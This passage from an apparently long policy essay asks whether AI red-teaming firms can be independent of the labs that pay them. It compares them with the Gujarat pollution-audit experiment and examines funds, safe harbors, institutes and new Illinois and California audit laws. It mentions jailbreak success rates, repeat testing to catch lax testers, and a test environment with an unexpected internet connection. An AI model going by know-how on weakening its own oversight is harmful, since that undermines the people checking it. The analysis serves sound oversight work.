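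We can't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. If the fund had only raised the fee, plants could still have bribed their auditors. Repeated readings by the colleges, without the other changes, would have left plants free to look for a lenient auditor, and auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency. A randomly assigned auditor would still have skipped the measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

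### From chimneys to language models

AI laboratories choose and pay their testers much as the plants in Gujarat did, so it is reasonable to expect some bias in the same direction. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI testing has no equivalent of the legal limit.

The limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. An auditor who wanted to pass a plant at 200 had to write down a false number, which a college could expose by measuring again. No regulator has set a maximum attack success rate, and the rate depends on how hard the tester tries. A tester who wanted to please Anthropic could, without falsifying anything, lead with the rate for a single attempt on Claude instead of the much higher rate for 100 attempts.

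Repeat checks would still be possible, but they would have to work differently. Replaying a tester's recorded attacks against the same version of a model would expose invented results but not a lack of effort. To detect that, a second team would have to attack the model from scratch.

Suppose the first team reports 20 weaknesses, the second reports 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses. If it is equally good at finding the others, its 25 are about half of the total, so the model has roughly 50 weaknesses and the first team missed 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The true total is probably higher than 50, because both teams tend to find the easiest weaknesses. Still, if the first team had reported only three of the weaknesses that the second found easily, it would have to explain why the others were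 missing from its report. A fund could base part of the testers' pay on such comparisons, as in Gujarat, though it would have to pay for two tests instead of one.

AI testers may also have reason to be too harsh. The auditors in Gujarat didn't sell chimney filters, but a company that sells guardrails has an incentive to be harsh with developers that don't pay it, as well as lenient with laboratories that do. A central fund would remove the incentive to be lenient, but the company would still have reason to be harsh.

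Random assignment was practical in Gujarat because there were plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 firms worked on the plants in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it had room for. But very few organisations can do what Irregular does, and a developer would object if random assignment gave its unreleased model to a firm owned by a competitor.

The effect on emissions is the least likely to carry over to language models. Plants cut their pollution because a regulator could fine them or turn off their power. More honest reports would help buyers choose a model, but a developer whose customers don't mind a weak one would have little reason to improve it.

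### Which remedies make a tester more independent?

Several arrangements could reduce a tester's dependence on the developer. None of them meets all five tests of independence.

| Arrangement | Free choice of target | Secure access | Independent pay | Free to publish | Survives a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for uninvited testing | Yes | Released models only | Not addressed | Yes, after notice | Yes |
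| Central fund with assigned testers | Fund decides | Only if developers must grant it | Yes | Fund decides | Not addressed |
| Government institute | Yes | Released models only | Yes | Government decides | Yes |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Yes | Released models only | Depends on donors | Unless a contract forbids it | Mostly |
| Evaluators inside the developer | Depends on terms | While the developer allows it | Depends on terms | Depends on terms | Depends on terms |

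### Testing without an invitation

Legal protection is the easiest remedy for developers to provide because it mostly requires them not to act against researchers. Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise "safe harbors", which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account closures as long as they followed established practices for disclosing security flaws.

The most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved this decision for themselves. Under such policies, a researcher does not learn whether the promise applies until the company has seen the result, even though embarrassing results are the ones for which researchers need protection.

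Safe harbors would also help commercial testers. A company that attacks released models on its own initiative would no longer risk losing its accounts, although it could still lose its contracts. But safe harbors wouldn't fund any testing, and a university group could rarely afford a contest like Gray Swan's.

Researchers also need a sensible place to report the flaws they find. Many attacks that work on one developer's model also work on others, so telling only Anthropic about a flaw may leave OpenAI's and Google's customers exposed. A reporting channel shared by all developers would solve this problem. It would also give researchers a dated record showing that they reported the flaw before publishing, which would help them rebut accusations of bad faith. The channel would need a deadline for repairs, or developers could use it to postpone publication indefinitely.

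### Changing who pays

A central fund for AI testing could copy the system in Gujarat. Suppose five developers each paid $4 million a year into a fund that bought 40 tests at $500,000 each and assigned the testers at random. A testing firm that published a harsh report on one developer would have no contract with that developer to lose.

But the firm would now depend on the fund. If the developers appointed its managers, they could together favour testers with mild methods. Any developer could also stop contributing after a bad year. A law could make contributions compulsory, or the government could pay from taxes.

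Such a reform has little precedent. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt it. In 2008 the attorney general of New York got the credit rating agencies to agree to a more modest change, payment in advance. AI testers could easily ask for the same. A company then couldn't withhold the fee because of an unfavorable report, but it could still decline to hire the tester again the next year.

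### Testers with nothing to sell

Government institutes don't need fees from the laboratories, so they are freer to displease them. The UK AI Security Institute was also more open about its testing accident in the summer of 2026 than Irregular was about its own.

These institutes still need a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and they depend on a government instead of a client. A government that wants a successful AI industry may prefer not to embarrass its own country's companies, and may be more eager to publish weaknesses in a foreign rival's model. Ministers can also cut an institute's budget or change its priorities, so it isn't fully independent just because nobody can buy it.

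Nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI can study weaknesses that no customer would pay to hear about. When FAR.AI published its results on DeepSeek, for example, it had no filter to sell to worried readers. Nobody can buy a nonprofit the way Check Point bought Lakera, although a laboratory can hire its best people. Donors can also have their own interests, especially if they own shares in AI companies. Like companies, nonprofits that want early access have to accept a developer's conditions, including any limits on publication.

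Non-commercial testers are therefore more useful for judging released models than for giving early warnings about unreleased ones. They also struggle to collect as many attacks as Gray Swan and Lakera do. Gray Swan's contests with the UK institute combined a company's data with a public body's freedom from sales pressure, which is probably better than either could manage alone.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see far more than a contractor who gets a finished model for three days. They might watch a dangerous ability develop during training, or notice that a supposedly isolated test environment has an internet connection.

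Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by psychologists and economists suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The experiment in Gujarat gives some reason for optimism, because auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator might see the developer's staff every day. The value of the pledges will depend on who employs the evaluators, whether the developer can remove one, and whether they can publish without its permission.

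### What the new laws mean by "independent"

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, commonly called SB 315. Frontier laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The Illinois bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendments, so the Senate's version should be final.

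California followed in September 2026 with two laws about auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. CalMatters reproduces their texts in *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026).

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above a set amount of training computation | Nobody under this law, which regulates auditors | Nobody, since the scheme is voluntary |
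| Main date | Yearly audits from 2028 | Auditors must register from 2029 | State must set criteria by 2028 |
| Can the audited company pay? | Yes, if pay doesn't depend on the result | Yes, reasonable compensation | Yes, at market rates, if pay doesn't depend on the result |
| Who gets the report | The developer, which must publish a redacted copy | The audited company | No rule for individual assessments |

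Under all three laws, the audited company picks and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that Duflo and colleagues replaced. None of the laws provides for a second team to repeat a sample of the auditor's work. In one respect Illinois is more lenient than Gujarat was before the experiment, because its audit rules don't limit how many years in a row a developer can keep the same auditor.

#### Illinois: no financial interest

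Under SB 315, a developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but the term clearly covers shares, so a developer couldn't hire an auditor it partly owns.

It is less clear whether an auditor could also sell the developer a guardrail. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* summarises the rule as allowing no financial interest except payment for the service. On that reading, income from a guardrail would probably disqualify the auditor. But the act says a developer may pay an auditor "for its services" and doesn't limit these to the audit. A supplier also doesn't ordinarily have an interest "in" its customer, so a developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that the sale is allowed.

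The auditor has to check whether the developer has complied with the act, but doesn't have to attack its models. Complying mainly means following a safety plan that the developer wrote. The plan concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model is dangerous. A developer that followed its plan could therefore pass the audit even if anybody could jailbreak its model.

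Critics noticed how much this leaves to the auditor. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, told a committee hearing he saw nothing in the bill that would stop his next-door neighbour from doing an audit. Senators then added requirements, and under the final text, auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair, even though the industry has its own reasons to oppose audits. Auditors in Gujarat cheated despite having a number to measure against, which auditors in Illinois won't have.

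The act is stronger on publication. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why. The report must also describe the auditor's method and the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it. Under OpenAI's published contract terms, by contrast, a tester's findings can stay secret until OpenAI approves their release. Under the act, however, the developer can still impose confidentiality on the auditor and stop it from taking notes or copying documents.

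#### California: no relationship that would impair judgment

AB 1405 has the strictest definition of the three. An auditor can't audit a company if the two have a financial, business, employment or other relationship that people would reasonably expect to impair the auditor's independence. The auditor also can't evaluate its own work, including any control it designed, installed or operated for the company.

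Under the second rule, a firm that runs the guardrail filter on a bank's chatbot can't audit the bank's compliance with state law if the bank relies on that filter to comply. If the filter has nothing to do with the audit, the general rule applies, and whether the firm can do the audit probably depends on how large the filter contract is compared with the audit fee. A $2 million filter contract would make most people doubt a $100,000 audit, but a small subscription might not.

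An earlier draft, which CalMatters also reproduces, barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking one during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and then immediately apply to the company. The law also exempts licensed accountants from its independence rules if they follow their profession's rules.

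SB 813 creates a voluntary seal of approval for auditors, which the state calls independent verification organizations. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, says they will have to "remain independent from the entities they assess". An earlier draft barred them from any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the companies they assessed. The final text mentions only operational and management dependence, and has the state consider whether an organization keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment.

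Because that word was dropped, a tester that gets 40% of its income from one laboratory could qualify under the final law if it persuaded the state that it manages the conflict well. It would plainly have failed the earlier test. The law also doesn't address whether the tester could sell the laboratory a filter.

Another change to SB 813 reduced companies' incentive to seek a lenient certifier. Earlier drafts would have helped a company defend itself in court if an approved organisation had certified its model. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to accept its conclusion.

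### Would the testing companies qualify?

Under AB 1405, the firms that already do the most for a laboratory would have the most difficulty auditing it. The ban on evaluating one's own work covers assessments as well as filters. Suppose OpenAI relied on Irregular's hacking tests to show that it had assessed a model's risks. An auditor would have to decide whether those tests were good enough, and Irregular couldn't judge its own tests, so it probably couldn't be both OpenAI's tester and its auditor. Illinois has no such rule, so Irregular might be able to do both jobs there, as long as its testing income doesn't count as a financial interest.

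Kolter's seat on OpenAI's board is an additional problem for Gray Swan. In California, it would probably prevent the company from auditing OpenAI. In Illinois, a board seat might not count as a financial interest unless it comes with shares or pay. The audit report might not mention the seat either, because it only has to list the conflicts of people involved in the audit, and Gray Swan could keep Kolter away from the work. These problems may remain hypothetical, since Gray Swan promised in 2024 never to become a compliance auditor.

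HiddenLayer has no known contract to test a laboratory's models for a system card, but Microsoft's venture fund owns part of it. If Microsoft counts as a large frontier developer, HiddenLayer probably couldn't audit Microsoft in either state. Cisco and Check Point sell so many products that a developer may already be their customer. This would be a business relationship under AB 1405, though a routine purchase of network equipment might be too small to matter.

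Promptfoo couldn't audit OpenAI in Illinois or California once OpenAI owned it. Anthropic would be unlikely to hire Promptfoo, but the wording of the Illinois act wouldn't stop it from doing so, because OpenAI's wish to see a competitor fail isn't a financial interest in that competitor. California's broader wording would probably prohibit such an audit.

Accounting firms seem better placed than any of these companies to win the audits. They know auditing standards and have a simpler route to compliance in California. In Illinois, they can show competence if they have contracted with people who understand frontier models. Those people will often work for testing companies, so a developer's regular tester could take part in the developer's audit as a subcontractor. In Illinois, the only clear safeguard against this would be the list of personal conflicts in the report.

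A testing company could instead give up a laboratory as a client to audit it. But if testing pays $2 million a year and the audit pays $200,000, few will make that trade. The best attack researchers would then keep working under private contracts, and the public audits would go to people who know less about how models fail.
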